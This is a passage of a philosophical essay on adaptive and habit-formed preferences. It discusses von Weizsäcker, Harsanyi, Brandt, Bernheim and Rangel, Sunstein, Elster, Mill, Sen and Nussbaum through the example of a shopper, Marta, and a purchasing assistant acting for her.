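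Von Weizsäcker proves that this holds beyond one convenient formula. If a person's tastes are conservative, meaning that she still prefers a change once she has adjusted to it, then under some further assumptions no improving sequence returns to its start. Conversely, if no such sequence returns to its start, and her long-run demand doesn't depend on her initial tastes, then a fixed ranking *V* exists and her tastes are conservative. He published a version for two goods in 1971, but many theorists then thought it could not be extended to more. His 2005 paper and later drafts extend it to any number of goods, and *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) develops it at book length.

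One simple proof assumes, unlike the rest of the theory, that utility levels are comparable. It also assumes that people get the most out of any basket once they are used to it. Each step in an improving sequence raises a person's utility by her old tastes, and getting used to the new basket either raises it again or leaves it the same. Her utility is therefore higher at the end than at the start, so she can't be back where she began. But tolerance can have the opposite effect, as when Marta got less out of eight coffees and four teas as she became used to them. The proof makes the result more intuitive but doesn't cover her coffee habit, and the main theorem needs other assumptions.

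### Why conservative tastes are not enough

Von Weizsäcker himself gives an example in which tastes are conservative and improvements still go in a circle. There are only three baskets, and a person's ranking of them depends on which one she is used to:

| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Her ranking is consistent at every moment. It is also conservative, in that she prefers B to A while used to A and still prefers B once used to it. The same holds for the moves from B to C and from C to A. These three moves take her back to A, so she could repeat the cycle forever while approving of every move.

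Three assumptions about tastes rule this out. Continuity means that a slight change in the baskets or in tastes does not reverse a definite preference. Non-satiation means that a person would rather have more of everything. Regularity restricts how differently two sets of tastes can rank baskets. With two goods, the baskets that a person likes exactly as much as a given one form a line, and different tastes give a second line through the same basket. Regularity requires the two lines to be identical or to meet only at that basket. The example with A, B and C has no such lines because there are no baskets between those three.

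With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also needs a "triangle condition". If someone can improve from one basket to another by way of a third, she must also be able to do so by way of some mixture of the starting and final baskets. He considers this natural for conservative people, since going through the mixture takes less change than going through the third basket. He also argues that a much weaker condition would not be enough, because if improvements never go in circles, any improving sequence between two baskets can be replaced by one that uses only combinations of those two. The condition is therefore reasonable for a theorist to assume, but it seems hard to check for a shopper who chooses among thousands of goods.

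### Do people resist change?

Economists have good evidence that people often value things more because they own them. In his British Academy lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker (2012) treats this endowment effect as a case of preference conservatism. If a teacher gives coffee mugs to a random half of a class and then lets the students trade, the owners typically ask for much more than the others are willing to pay.

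Von Weizsäcker also argues that people with the opposite kind of tastes would be easy to exploit, so learning and evolution should have made them rare. Suppose a man sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys it back for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. Each step was an improvement by his tastes at the time, but he is back where he started, and someone else has made €200 from trading with him.

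Von Weizsäcker also takes the stability of human behaviour and institutions as support. The economist Christoph Vanberg (not Viktor Vanberg, whose choice individualism he draws on) disputes this inference in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on von Weizsäcker's theory. He argues that people who always turned against what they had would be unpredictable, but that people could be fairly predictable without following either that pattern or a conservative one. He also points out that institutions and behaviour change all the time. He accepts, however, that conservatism describes many ordinary habits, such as liking the food one is used to.

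An obvious problem is that people also like variety. Someone who has eaten meat for three days may want fish today, and after a few days of fish she will want meat again. Each switch is an improvement, but together they bring her back to where she started. Von Weizsäcker answers that the economist should look at longer periods. Over a month, she eats a fairly steady mixture of meat and fish, and she can become attached to that mixture, as Argentinians become used to eating a lot of meat. A taste for variety is then compatible with fixed preferences, and therefore with conservative preferences, of which fixed ones are a special case.

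This seems right about meat and fish. The person wants the alternation itself, so she isn't being fooled when she comes back to meat. But the answer gives the economist a lot of freedom, because almost any pattern of changing choices looks steady over a long enough period. To test the theory, he has to choose the period before he looks at the results.

The 2005 paper, by contrast, treats a liking for change in itself as a sign of "anti-adaptive" preferences. Someone with such preferences may follow a series of apparent improvements and end up no better off. Marta, who buys five phones in five years, could be an example of either kind. She may have become attached to a habit of replacing her phone every year. Or she may tire of each phone simply because she owns it, and would pay to swap it for another model and then pay again to get the first one back. If a new model came out every year,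 her purchase records would look much the same in either case. The assistant could learn more by asking whether she would like one of her old phones back.

### Tastes that other people form

Von Weizsäcker's core model covers only the effect of a person's own past consumption on their tastes, so it leaves out custom. Suppose Marta's neighbours start giving more expensive wedding presents, and her usual present now seems stingy to her. The model cannot represent this, because her tastes have changed while her own consumption has stayed the same.

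He does discuss the influence of other people elsewhere. In his 2005 paper he claims to extend the theory to such influences, and in his British Academy lecture he treats imitation as the social counterpart of conservatism. Liking what others have is similar to liking what one had yesterday. Von Weizsäcker (2017) later argues, in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, that the influences on people's preferences must compete to be legitimate.

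Besides imitating one another, people often want to be different, out of the desire for distinction that Stigler and Becker use to explain fashion. Suppose Marta wants to give the same kind of present as her sister-in-law, who wants to give a different kind from Marta. Whenever one of them switches, the other has a reason to switch too. Each switch is an improvement for the person who makes it, yet they can keep going in circles even with only two kinds of present to choose from. A ranking that covered custom would have to specify who imitates whom, and we can't learn that from one person's purchases.

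### Is a reachable life a better one?

Even when *V* exists, it shows only which baskets a person can reach by steps she would accept. To treat the end of such a sequence as better than its start, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, a person prefers an improving sequence to staying where she is, provided she expects that improvements will not lead in a circle. She may know that her tastes will change on the way without knowing exactly how. He calls the axiom rather weak and says it is the only place where his theory compares different tastes.

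The axiom may be the least secure part of the theory. Christoph Vanberg accepts that many people would agree to learn the piano even though it will change what they enjoy. He finds the axiom much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco, where tastes are conservative in von Weizsäcker's sense. Suppose someone who smokes one cigarette a day would rather smoke two, once used to two would rather smoke four, and so on up to twenty. Each increase is an improvement when she makes it, and once she is used to twenty she prefers twenty to one. *V* therefore ranks twenty above one. But if she could see the whole series in advance, she might well choose never to start.

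One advantage of Becker and Murphy's theory is that it can count a smoker's falling satisfaction as a loss, because it assumes his utility function is fixed. Von Weizsäcker's theory cannot, because it does not compare satisfaction under different tastes, but it does not have to assume that smokers plan their whole lives with accurate foresight. Someone who rejects both assumptions needs another way to distinguish learning the piano from learning to smoke.

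Vanberg's other main objection is that *V* might be used to justify force. In the concert example, *V* ranks (9, 0.8) above (2, 2), although Marta would refuse to move directly from (2, 2) to (9, 0.8). If *V* shows what is really better for her, an official might feel entitled to impose the move, as a parent may force a child to practise the piano. One of von Weizsäcker's own examples of habit formation comes close to this. He writes that the Prussian kings had to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, but that once the subjects were used to potatoes, they preferred them to other staple foods.

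Von Weizsäcker can reply that the Improvement Axiom is about a series of steps that the person accepts. It supports offering the steps or making them affordable, but does not directly support imposing the result. The difference matters in a case he discusses, where a person's long-run habits depend on where she starts. She may settle on one way of life even though her income would also pay for one that is better by the standard of *V*. The steps between the two may cost more than either, and she may never think of looking so far from what she knows. Von Weizsäcker calls this psychic provincialism. He imagines an authority that encourages her to borrow the money and move gradually, or a doctor who advises her to live more healthily, but he warns that she may not seek or follow such advice.

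The reply makes *V* safer to use but less important. Vanberg points out that a choice individualist doesn't need such a ranking, whether or not tastes are conservative. He also objects that the axiom is about whole sequences of baskets, while elsewhere in the theory people rank baskets at a particular time. If Marta can rank sequences, the assistant could ask her which one she wants.

*V* is still useful when nobody can ask her, or when she can't imagine the alternatives well enough to answer. It gives an assistant that is about to suggest something new a reason to avoid leading her in circles. The official with the two school systems can also use it, by checking whether people could move from one system to the other through reforms they would welcome at each stage, but could not move back in the same way. If so, the official would have a reason to favour the second system, and that reason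 would not simply repeat the preferences of its graduates.

In practice, it would be hard to find out whether such a series of reforms exists. Von Weizsäcker observes that people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland complain about their health systems but would vote by large majorities to keep them. He suspects that the three systems are at different levels of *V*, so that a series of acceptable reforms could in theory lead from one to another. But he does not say which is highest, and a vote in each country would only show that people are used to what they have. The early reforms might also need a larger budget, but governments usually want health reforms to save money.

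Acceptance at every step may also be too weak a safeguard. Suppose Marta is used to (9, 0.8), and somebody wants her to give up concerts and eat out instead. With the tastes in the example, 48 equal proportional steps would take her to (0.9, 9), which is 0.9 concerts and nine restaurant meals a month. She would approve of every step, and *V* would rise by about 6 percent. At one step a month, this would take four years. She would have refused the whole exchange at the start, and by the end she would refuse to reverse it. Vanberg worries that an official could use *V* to justify force, but someone who offered small steps could change Marta's life just as much without force.

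Whether that would be good for her may depend on what she would have thought of the whole series if she had seen it beforehand. Someone who would love the life with nine restaurant meals might agree to it at once if she could properly imagine it, and a teenager who could see herself smoking twenty cigarettes a day might refuse the first one. Neither judgment affects *V*, because it is built only from the tastes a person actually has at each step.

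## The view that only corrected preferences count

On the view that only corrected preferences count, someone who acts for a teenager should serve the preferences she would have if she could foresee where her choices lead. Most teenagers don't see that far ahead, but one who refuses her first cigarette because she foresees smoking twenty a day is acting on a corrected preference. The agent can then judge by the teenager's standards without being bound by her mistakes. But the agent has to decide what counts as a mistake, which is difficult when habit and custom have shaped her preferences.

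### True and manifest preferences

This view rests on a distinction that the economist John Harsanyi drew, having earlier counted educating people's tastes as part of a community's economic problem. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he describes a person's manifest preferences as the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi would measure a society's welfare by true preferences alone, and would exclude sadism, envy and malice even when they are true preferences.

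Harsanyi also accepts a principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the ultimate criterion of what is good for him. On this principle, someone can want what is bad for him only if that want conflicts with his own deeper preferences. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't work because he believes it is the best one. If he knew the facts, he would ask for the one that works. We can say this without imposing a standard on Ron, because he already wants to get well.

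Coffee is a less clear case. Harsanyi's paper includes a habitual coffee drinker who has found over many years that coffee satisfies him in the morning. He has tried few other drinks and hasn't looked into their costs or health effects, so he can't conclude that he would choose coffee with full information. Harsanyi adds that this hardly matters. A better drink would probably make little difference to the man's life, and a settled preference saves him from deciding every morning. These are good reasons for Marta's assistant to leave her coffee alone even if her habit has never passed the test, but poor ones for leaving her in a pension fund that she picked just as casually fifteen years ago.

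Acquired tastes raise a further problem. After some months of drinking either coffee A or coffee B, Marta would prefer the one she was used to, so it isn't clear which she would prefer if she were fully informed. The philosopher James Griffin describes a similar case, in which a man dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi answers that the man has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate, but not with an untrained one. By the same reasoning, Marta should compare whole courses of action. Suppose she now drinks A, which gives her 10 units of satisfaction a week, while B would give her 7 for the first eight weeks and 11 after that. If she switched, she would lose 24 units over the first eight weeks and then gain one a week, so she would come out ahead after 32 weeks. If she knew this, she might want to switch, unless she was about to move to a town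 where nobody sells B.

Full information would not free people from custom. Harsanyi argues that correct information is the same for everyone, so any differences between people's informed preferences must come from their inborn drives, their experiences and the social influences on them. If Marta knows what wedding presents cost and what couples do with them, and still wants to give what her neighbours give, her preference is informed. Harsanyi does exclude what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or tastes that people pretend to have because they are fashionable, until they convince themselves. Marta's wish to follow the custom therefore counts if she really cares about it, but not if she has only talked herself into caring. Her assistant would find it hard to tell which is true, and Marta might too.

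Harsanyi is also cautious about what an agent may do with a corrected preference. He thinks nobody is obliged to buy an alcoholic another drink, but generally nobody may forcibly stop him from drinking. An assistant is in a more awkward position than a friend in a bar, because Marta hired it to buy things for her. If it refuses to order a phone she has asked for, it fails to do its job.

### Which wants survive the facts

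The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test in 1979 that relies more on psychology. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt asks whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly brought the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive and irrational if it would not. Brandt calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. It excludes the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificial relaxation, so that only facts and logic can change the desire. Brandt meant people to use the test in practical decisions. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy.

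Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires, which are desires for things a person wants for their own sake. Marta may buy her brand only because she thinks it is the best in the shop. That is a belief about how to get good coffee, and a blind tasting could change it. But if she loves the taste, she could love it just as much after thinking about the prices and merits of other coffees every day for a month. The test therefore treats her love of a familiar taste differently from her loyalty to a brand she keeps because she has tried no other.

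Brandt accepted that some desires would resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and his definition counts these desires as rational. The more deeply an upbringing has fixed a desire, then, the more likely it is to pass his test. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers would also pass, as would those of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job. He suggests that desires could instead be divided into three classes. Irrational desires would change under the test, rational ones would arise or grow stronger, and those it did not affect would be neither. The third class seems to fit Marta's love of her coffee better than "rational" does, because the facts give her no reason to lose it and no particular reason to have it.

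The test might also condemn too much, since a person could perhaps weaken almost any learned liking by dwelling on the right facts for long enough. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that dwelling on the facts would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this reply because what would happen is just as hypothetical as what conceivably might. But the two are different, since we can know that a grain of salt would dissolve in water even if nobody has put it there. It is harder to know what Brandt's procedure would do to a taste for coffee or a wedding custom, because hardly anyone has tried it, whereas chemists have tested salt many times.

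Harsanyi objected to Brandt's test with the case of a drug addict who concludes, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, but whose craving survives cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt's test classes the craving as rational. Harsanyi asks why the man should let an arbitrary psychological procedure overrule his own judgment when he could still try medication or hypnosis. In Harsanyi's theory, the addict's informed preference is the one he reaches by careful reflection, and his willingness to seek help is evidence that he means it. Harsanyi's account is also the better one for Marta's phones. Her excitement about a new model might survive any number of facts about the old one, but if she decides on reflection that she would rather stop replacing her phone, her assistant should help her stop.

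### Ranking options by the choices that remain

Harsanyi and Brandt both rely on what people would want in circumstances they may never experience. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rely only on what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish the options in a choice from its "ancillary conditions". These are features of the setting that may affect what a person picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. An example is a box that someone has ticked in advance. (The paper appeared in its final form in 2009.)

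The method has two stages. The analyst first excludes choices made in settings that confused or manipulated the chooser. Among the choices that remain, option *x* is better than option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose Marta has made these six choices in an online shop, where A is her usual coffee:

| Choice | Coffees on offer | Setting | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
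| 1 | A, B | A ticked in advance | A |
| 2 | A, B | Advertisement for B | B |
| 3 | A, C | Plain form | A |
| 4 | B, C | Plain form | B |
| 5 | A, B, C | A ticked in advance | A |
| 6 | A, B, C | Advertisement for B | B |

If the analyst keeps all six choices, A and B both rank above C, because Marta never picks C when either is available. Neither A nor B ranks above the other, since she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. If the analyst excludes choices 1 and 5 because the ticked box let her buy without looking, B ranks above A, and A above C. If the analyst instead excludes choices 2 and 6 because the advertisement misled her, A ranks first and B second. Excluding all four would leave no choices from which to rank A against B. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by assuming that at least one acceptable choice remains from every finite set of options. Marta's behaviour is the same in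 every case, and the ranking changes only because the analyst excludes different choices.

An important virtue of the rule is that its rankings never go in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If all three were on offer, Marta could not pick any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But she has to pick something, so such a circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice that the analyst has kept. For this reason, nothing Marta picks can count as a mistake under the rule unless the analyst has excluded that choice at the first stage, where all the correcting happens.

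The rule also gives strange results for habits. If Marta buys A 180 times and B once, on a whim, with both on the shelf each time, A no longer ranks above B. If she buys A 181 times without looking at the rest of the shelf, A ranks above everything on it, so the preference she has examined least gives the clearest ranking. An analyst could exclude the purchases she made without paying attention, but that would leave little except the comparison she made fifteen years ago.

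Bernheim and Rangel offer a useful way to decide which effects of habit to ignore. They ask whether a condition affects how a person experiences an option or only how she chooses it. The colour of a car stays the same when a planner picks the car for its owner, so colour is a feature of the car. The moment at which the owner chooses is a condition of the choosing, because it refers to the chooser. By this test, the familiar taste of Marta's coffee is a feature of the coffee, since she will enjoy it whoever orders it. Her neighbours' expectations are a feature of the wedding present, because the neighbours will judge it whoever buys it. But her hand's automatic movement towards the usual bag affects only her choosing. An assistant using this test could ignore the automatic part of her habit and still take account of what she has come to like.

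### Is there a rational self underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists often have no standard for calling the excluded choices mistakes, as they are supposed to be. They criticise a common approach in behavioural economics, which treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. In their view, economists who take this approach picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists study the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent inside has coherent preferences without explaining how it would reason or where its preferences would come from.

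Some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, some customers fail to choose the cheapest supplier, and Infante and colleagues agree that it's reasonable to call this an error. The customers want to pay less, and anyone can check which price is lower. Most inconsistent choices, such as those produced by the endowment effect, can't be checked against an independent standard like this. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median value of a mug was $7.12 for students selling one they had just received and $3.12 for students choosing between a mug and money, although both groups could go home with either a mug or money. Such a small difference in procedure hardly seems a good reason to more than double the value of a mug. But the results don't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

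One way to "correct" such figures is to estimate how much extra weight people give to losses and then remove it. Infante and colleagues describe such a method for doctors choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. For the mug, it would presumably bring the sellers' price down towards the choosers'. That may be harmless when the owners have had their mugs for only a few minutes. But a person who has had something for fifteen years may have good reason to feel its loss more than she would have enjoyed gaining it, and the same correction would remove that attachment as if it were a bias.

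Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake over fruit in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner would be unaffected by the cake's position, and there is no obvious reason to think he would be. Knowing everything about the cake and the fruit would not tell him how much he felt like eating either, and seeing the cake might still make him want it. If so, his preference depends on the layout of the counter even though he has made no error.

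*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, the economist can work towards a coherent set of preferences without finding a perfect reasoner inside Marta. But this leaves open which coherent set to choose. In the online shop, for example, the rankings A above B above C and B above A above C are both coherent.

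Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification in a 2012 book, has a better answer because he treats preferences only as evidence of what makes a life go well. An economist who takes this view can give less weight to a hasty choice without claiming to know what a perfect reasoner would have chosen, much as a court gives less weight to a witness who saw an accident in the dark. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it criticises.

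Bernheim's defence predates their critique. He argues that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, so they need no rational self whose wishes the choices reveal. According to the abstract of *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, their criterion also avoids assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. This is a good defence of the second stage of the method, which leaves A and B unranked when Marta's choices conflict, but it works less well for the first stage. Infante and colleagues report that Bernheim and Rangel would treat a choice as suspect when its setting impairs a person's ability to attend to information, process it or do what she intends. An analyst who excludes a choice for the last of these reasons must have some idea of what the person intended, apart from what she chose.

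*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the problem as a conflict between axioms. Economists who want to infer a person's welfare from context-dependent behaviour can require that her welfare does not depend on context, or they can follow consumer sovereignty. Marta's two answers in the online shop show why it's hard to do both. If her choice always shows what is better for her, then the better coffee changes with a ticked box. If a ticked box can't make a coffee better, at least one of her choices was wrong. (Sugden's criterion of opportunity avoids the conflict by not ranking her coffees at all.)

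### The corrector's own customs

Whoever corrects a preference has habits and a culture too. Harsanyi admits part of the problem in a note to his later paper. Nobody has direct access to the facts, so an observer has to infer another person's informed preferences from the best information he has. Two observers with different information may therefore correct the same person in different ways. If the person corrects her own preferences, she uses the same beliefs that produced them, so she finds nothing to correct.

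Harsanyi suggests discovering a person's informed preferences by looking at what knowledgeable people value, as well as at the person's own preferences. If most people who know a benefit well prize it, someone who ignores it would probably prize it too if she knew more. This is sensible advice about medicine, and even about friendship, as long as one allows for people who find friendships difficult. But people who know a great deal about coffee have usually learned to like what other enthusiasts like. An assistant that asked them might mistake a difference in custom for an error in Marta's preference for a dark supermarket blend.

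Harsanyi's way of recognising spurious preferences has a similar weakness. He says the more incomprehensible and pointless someone's behaviour looks, the more plausible it is that a psychological disturbance explains it. Few would disagree about his example, John Rawls's imaginary man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But someone from a place where guests bring a bottle of wine to a wedding might find it just as incomprehensible that Marta's neighbours each give a month's wages.

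Some lists of errors include habit and custom. Hausman's examples of flaws that should make an analyst distrust a preference, as Infante and colleagues quote them, include inertia and conformity along with overconfidence and addiction. An analyst who took the list literally would distrust Marta's coffee and her wedding presents before asking whether she had thought about either. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* goes further, proposing to discount even informed preferences when they reflect inborn or acquired tendencies to be irrational, such as caring too little about one's future welfare. The proposal makes sense if happiness is the standard, but it gives up what made Harsanyi's view attractive, that the person's own preferences are decisive.

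An agent can limit the damage by correcting only errors the person would recognise by her own standards. If two bags contain the same beans and Marta's costs €2 more, the assistant can tell her and expect her to agree she was wasting money. If it thinks her taste is unadventurous, it can offer her a sample.

### Preferences that the law helps to make

The most ambitious form of correction would remove every outside influence and serve whatever preference remained. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason to doubt that anything would remain. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will end up using a resource in the same way whoever the law first gives it to. In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993), Sunstein objects that the theorem takes preferences as fixed, while people often value a right more because the law has given it to them.

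Suppose a factory would pay €500 a month for the right to pollute the air over Marta's village. If the law lets it pollute, the villagers would pay €300 a month to stop it, which is too little. If the law gives them a right to clean air, they would want €700 to give it up, which is more than the factory will pay. So the factory pollutes under one law and not under the other, and each outcome fits the preferences that people have under that law. Sunstein argues that a government can't settle the question by asking what people would want if there were no law. Any society short of anarchy has to give the right to somebody, so nobody can observe the preferences that people would have before the right was assigned.

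He adds that people may express different preferences in different roles, for example when they vote on environmental rules and when they shop. A villager who votes for compulsory recycling but throws away her own newspapers has not obviously made a mistake in either case.

Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, uses "preference sovereignty" for economists' norm of judging policies by how well they satisfy people's tastes. For a given initial distribution of wealth, the best outcome under this norm is the one that leaves no further gains from trade, and economists define those gains relative to fixed preferences. In the village, no mutually beneficial bargain remains under either law, so both outcomes meet this standard. Economists can therefore use the norm to approve the bargaining but not to choose between the laws.

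Better information sometimes makes the outcome the same under either law. If the villagers learn that the smoke is more harmful than they had thought, and their figures rise from €300 and €700 to €600 and €1,200, the air will end up clean whoever starts with the right. If the figures rise only to €450 and €900, the outcome still depends on who starts with it. Sunstein's argument is therefore compatible with correcting plain errors of fact, even though nobody can remove every influence.

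People can also keep a preference after learning where it came from. A villager may understand that she would ask less for clean air if the law had favoured the factory, and still want €700 for it. Marta may learn that she came to like her coffee only because the village shop sold no other, try five others, and go back to it. She would then have the relevant facts and no error in her reasoning, so anyone who still wanted to set her preference aside would have to object to its origin.

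## The view that a preference's origin can disqualify it

Marta and Anna drink the same coffee. Both have tried five others, still rank it first, and would pay up to €2 a bag more for it. Anna first chose it from a full shelf, while Marta's preference began as an adaptive one, formed when the village shop sold nothing else. An assistant that considers only what the two women want, or would want with full information, has to treat their preferences alike. Some philosophers think an assistant may instead give Marta's preference less weight because of how she acquired it.

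### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, used the fable of the fox and the grapes to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants overall. (He returned to the problem in the *Sour grapes* chapter of his 1983 book.) Suppose someone keeps the fox away from the grapes. The fox loses nothing by his own ranking, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he expected to go without them, so his ranking can hardly justify keeping him away. Galbraith had objected to wants created by production on similar grounds.

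Several other processes can leave a person wanting only what she can get, and Elster distinguishes them from the fox's. One is learning. A farm labourer who prefers the country might move to the city for work and, after a year, prefer the city. If he has learned what city life is like, his new preference deserves more weight than the old one, because he now knows both places. But he may only have resigned himself to where he is. Elster suggests considering what would happen if he moved back. He would still know about the city, so if he came to prefer the country again just by living there, his preferences were following his situation. An official who consulted them would find that either place was best once the man lived there. A preference that wouldn't reverse isn't proof of learning, however, since some addictions are also irreversible and teach the addict nothing.

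Elster remarks in a note that strong forms of the conservative tastes von Weizsäcker describes resemble the fox's adaptation, because the person systematically comes to value more highly whatever is most available.

People can also reduce their wants on purpose, as when a Stoic or a Buddhist who is tired of frustration decides to want less. Elster calls this character planning. The planner knows what she is doing, while the fox's preferences change without his awareness. The results often differ too. Elster imagines a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. The fox's method resembles the first, and it tends to leave people wanting even less than they could get.

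Elster thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains as governing oneself. Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) offers a reason. Adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes while telling himself he did so because they hung too high. Colburn also considers someone who tries and fails to change her own tastes, then asks an expert in covert methods to change them. She doesn't notice the methods working, but she chose to use them. Marta could give her assistant a similar job.

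The distinction may still excuse too many preferences. The philosopher David Zimmerman, whom Colburn discusses, worries about people whose options have shrunk drastically and who then consciously try to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy. They plan their characters as deliberately as any Stoic, but their contentment seems a poor reason to leave their options as they are.

Elster condemns outright deliberately shaping other people's wants, but he doubts that rulers can often do it. Although rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, he thinks the subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable. An agent who checked suspicious preferences only for manipulation would therefore miss many of the cases that worry Elster.

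### What happens when the options widen

Elster also proposes a check that doesn't require knowing anyone's private thoughts. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, then her want isn't caused by a lack of alternatives. Suppose the village shop starts selling four other coffees at the same price. If Marta drops her old brand as soon as she can, she probably preferred it because the shop had no others.

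He tentatively adds a more formal condition. If a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she has one set of options, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* when she has another. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or begin to rank things she used to be indifferent between. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but giving them up shouldn't reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries.

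Neither check settles Marta's case. If she switches after tasting the new coffees, she may simply have learned something. To find out, the assistant would have to take the new coffees away and see whether she again thought her old one was the best, which it has no business doing. If she stays with her old brand, she is no longer doing so out of necessity, but she may be doing so out of a fifteen-year habit that began in necessity. Elster accepts that a want can pass his check and still come from some other disreputable process.

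### Is contentment worth less if people adapted to get it?

If Marta is happy with her coffee, it isn't obvious why anyone should care how she came to be happy with it. Elster answers with the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines that it raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them. The following figures for average satisfaction are invented, but they fit his assumptions:

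| Tastes formed in | Village life | Early industrial life | Industrial life with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The village | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Early industrial society | 4 | 7 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people before industrialisation have a satisfaction level of 10 and want nothing else. Afterwards they are at 7, would fall to 4 if they went back, and want something they can't yet have that would put them at 9. An economist who uses only rankings can't say whether the change was good, because each set of tastes gives a different answer. One who can add up satisfaction has to call it bad, since people went from 10 to 7. Elster finds this unacceptable. If the smallest loss of welfare always outweighed even the largest gain in autonomy, he argues, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

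Elster mentions some evidence that better prospects can make people less content. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US forces in the Second World War, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. Perhaps soldiers with no prospects had stopped wanting promotion, and better prospects made them want it again. But the sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes, and the correlation fits both explanations equally well. Elster admits that this leaves a gap in his argument. If people are frustrated because they expected too much, a utilitarian can dismiss the frustration as a product of false beliefs, and need not accept that autonomy is worth the frustration.

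A larger gap in his argument is that he can name many processes that make a want less a person's own, but he says he has no criterion for an autonomous want. Without one, it is hard to know how much autonomy the workers gained in return for the three points of satisfaction they lost.

### Custom and accepted deprivation

John Stuart Mill had similar doubts about custom. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that someone who does a thing only because it is the custom "makes no choice". The people whose experience shaped the custom, he argued, may have seen too little or misunderstood what they saw. The custom may also suit most people but not the person following it. Even if it is good and suits her, following it merely as a custom gives her no practice in judging or in wanting things for herself. By this standard, even if Marta's wedding presents are just what each couple needs, her assistant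 may learn little from them about what she wants.

Defenders of male authority said that women consented to it. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill replied that many women did not, and that the consent of the rest proved little, because men had brought them up from their earliest years to think submission was in their nature. Mill attributed their acceptance to deliberate training, while Elster mostly explains such acceptance as a way people protect themselves from frustration. Mill's remedy, which works on either account, was to remove the barriers and see what women do. He pointed out that nobody would need to forbid women from doing something they were really unable to do.

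Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum brought the problem into modern economics and philosophy. Sen often cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. An official who relied on complaints would have sent the doctors to the men. However, the survey asked about health, so the widows may still have wanted to be well but misjudged their condition. Elster distinguishes this kind of mistake from a change in what people want. Better information could correct the widows' mistake, and their wants might need no correction.

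Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme brought them together to discuss their lives, they seem to have felt no anger about this. Afterwards they were far more discontented, and they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. This is much closer to Elster's workers, since the women became less satisfied as their sense of what was possible grew. But they presumably also learned that the government owed them these things, and someone may stay quiet about a want simply because she sees no one to complain to. (Both Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should judge lives by what people are able to do and be.)

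### Tests that an agent could apply

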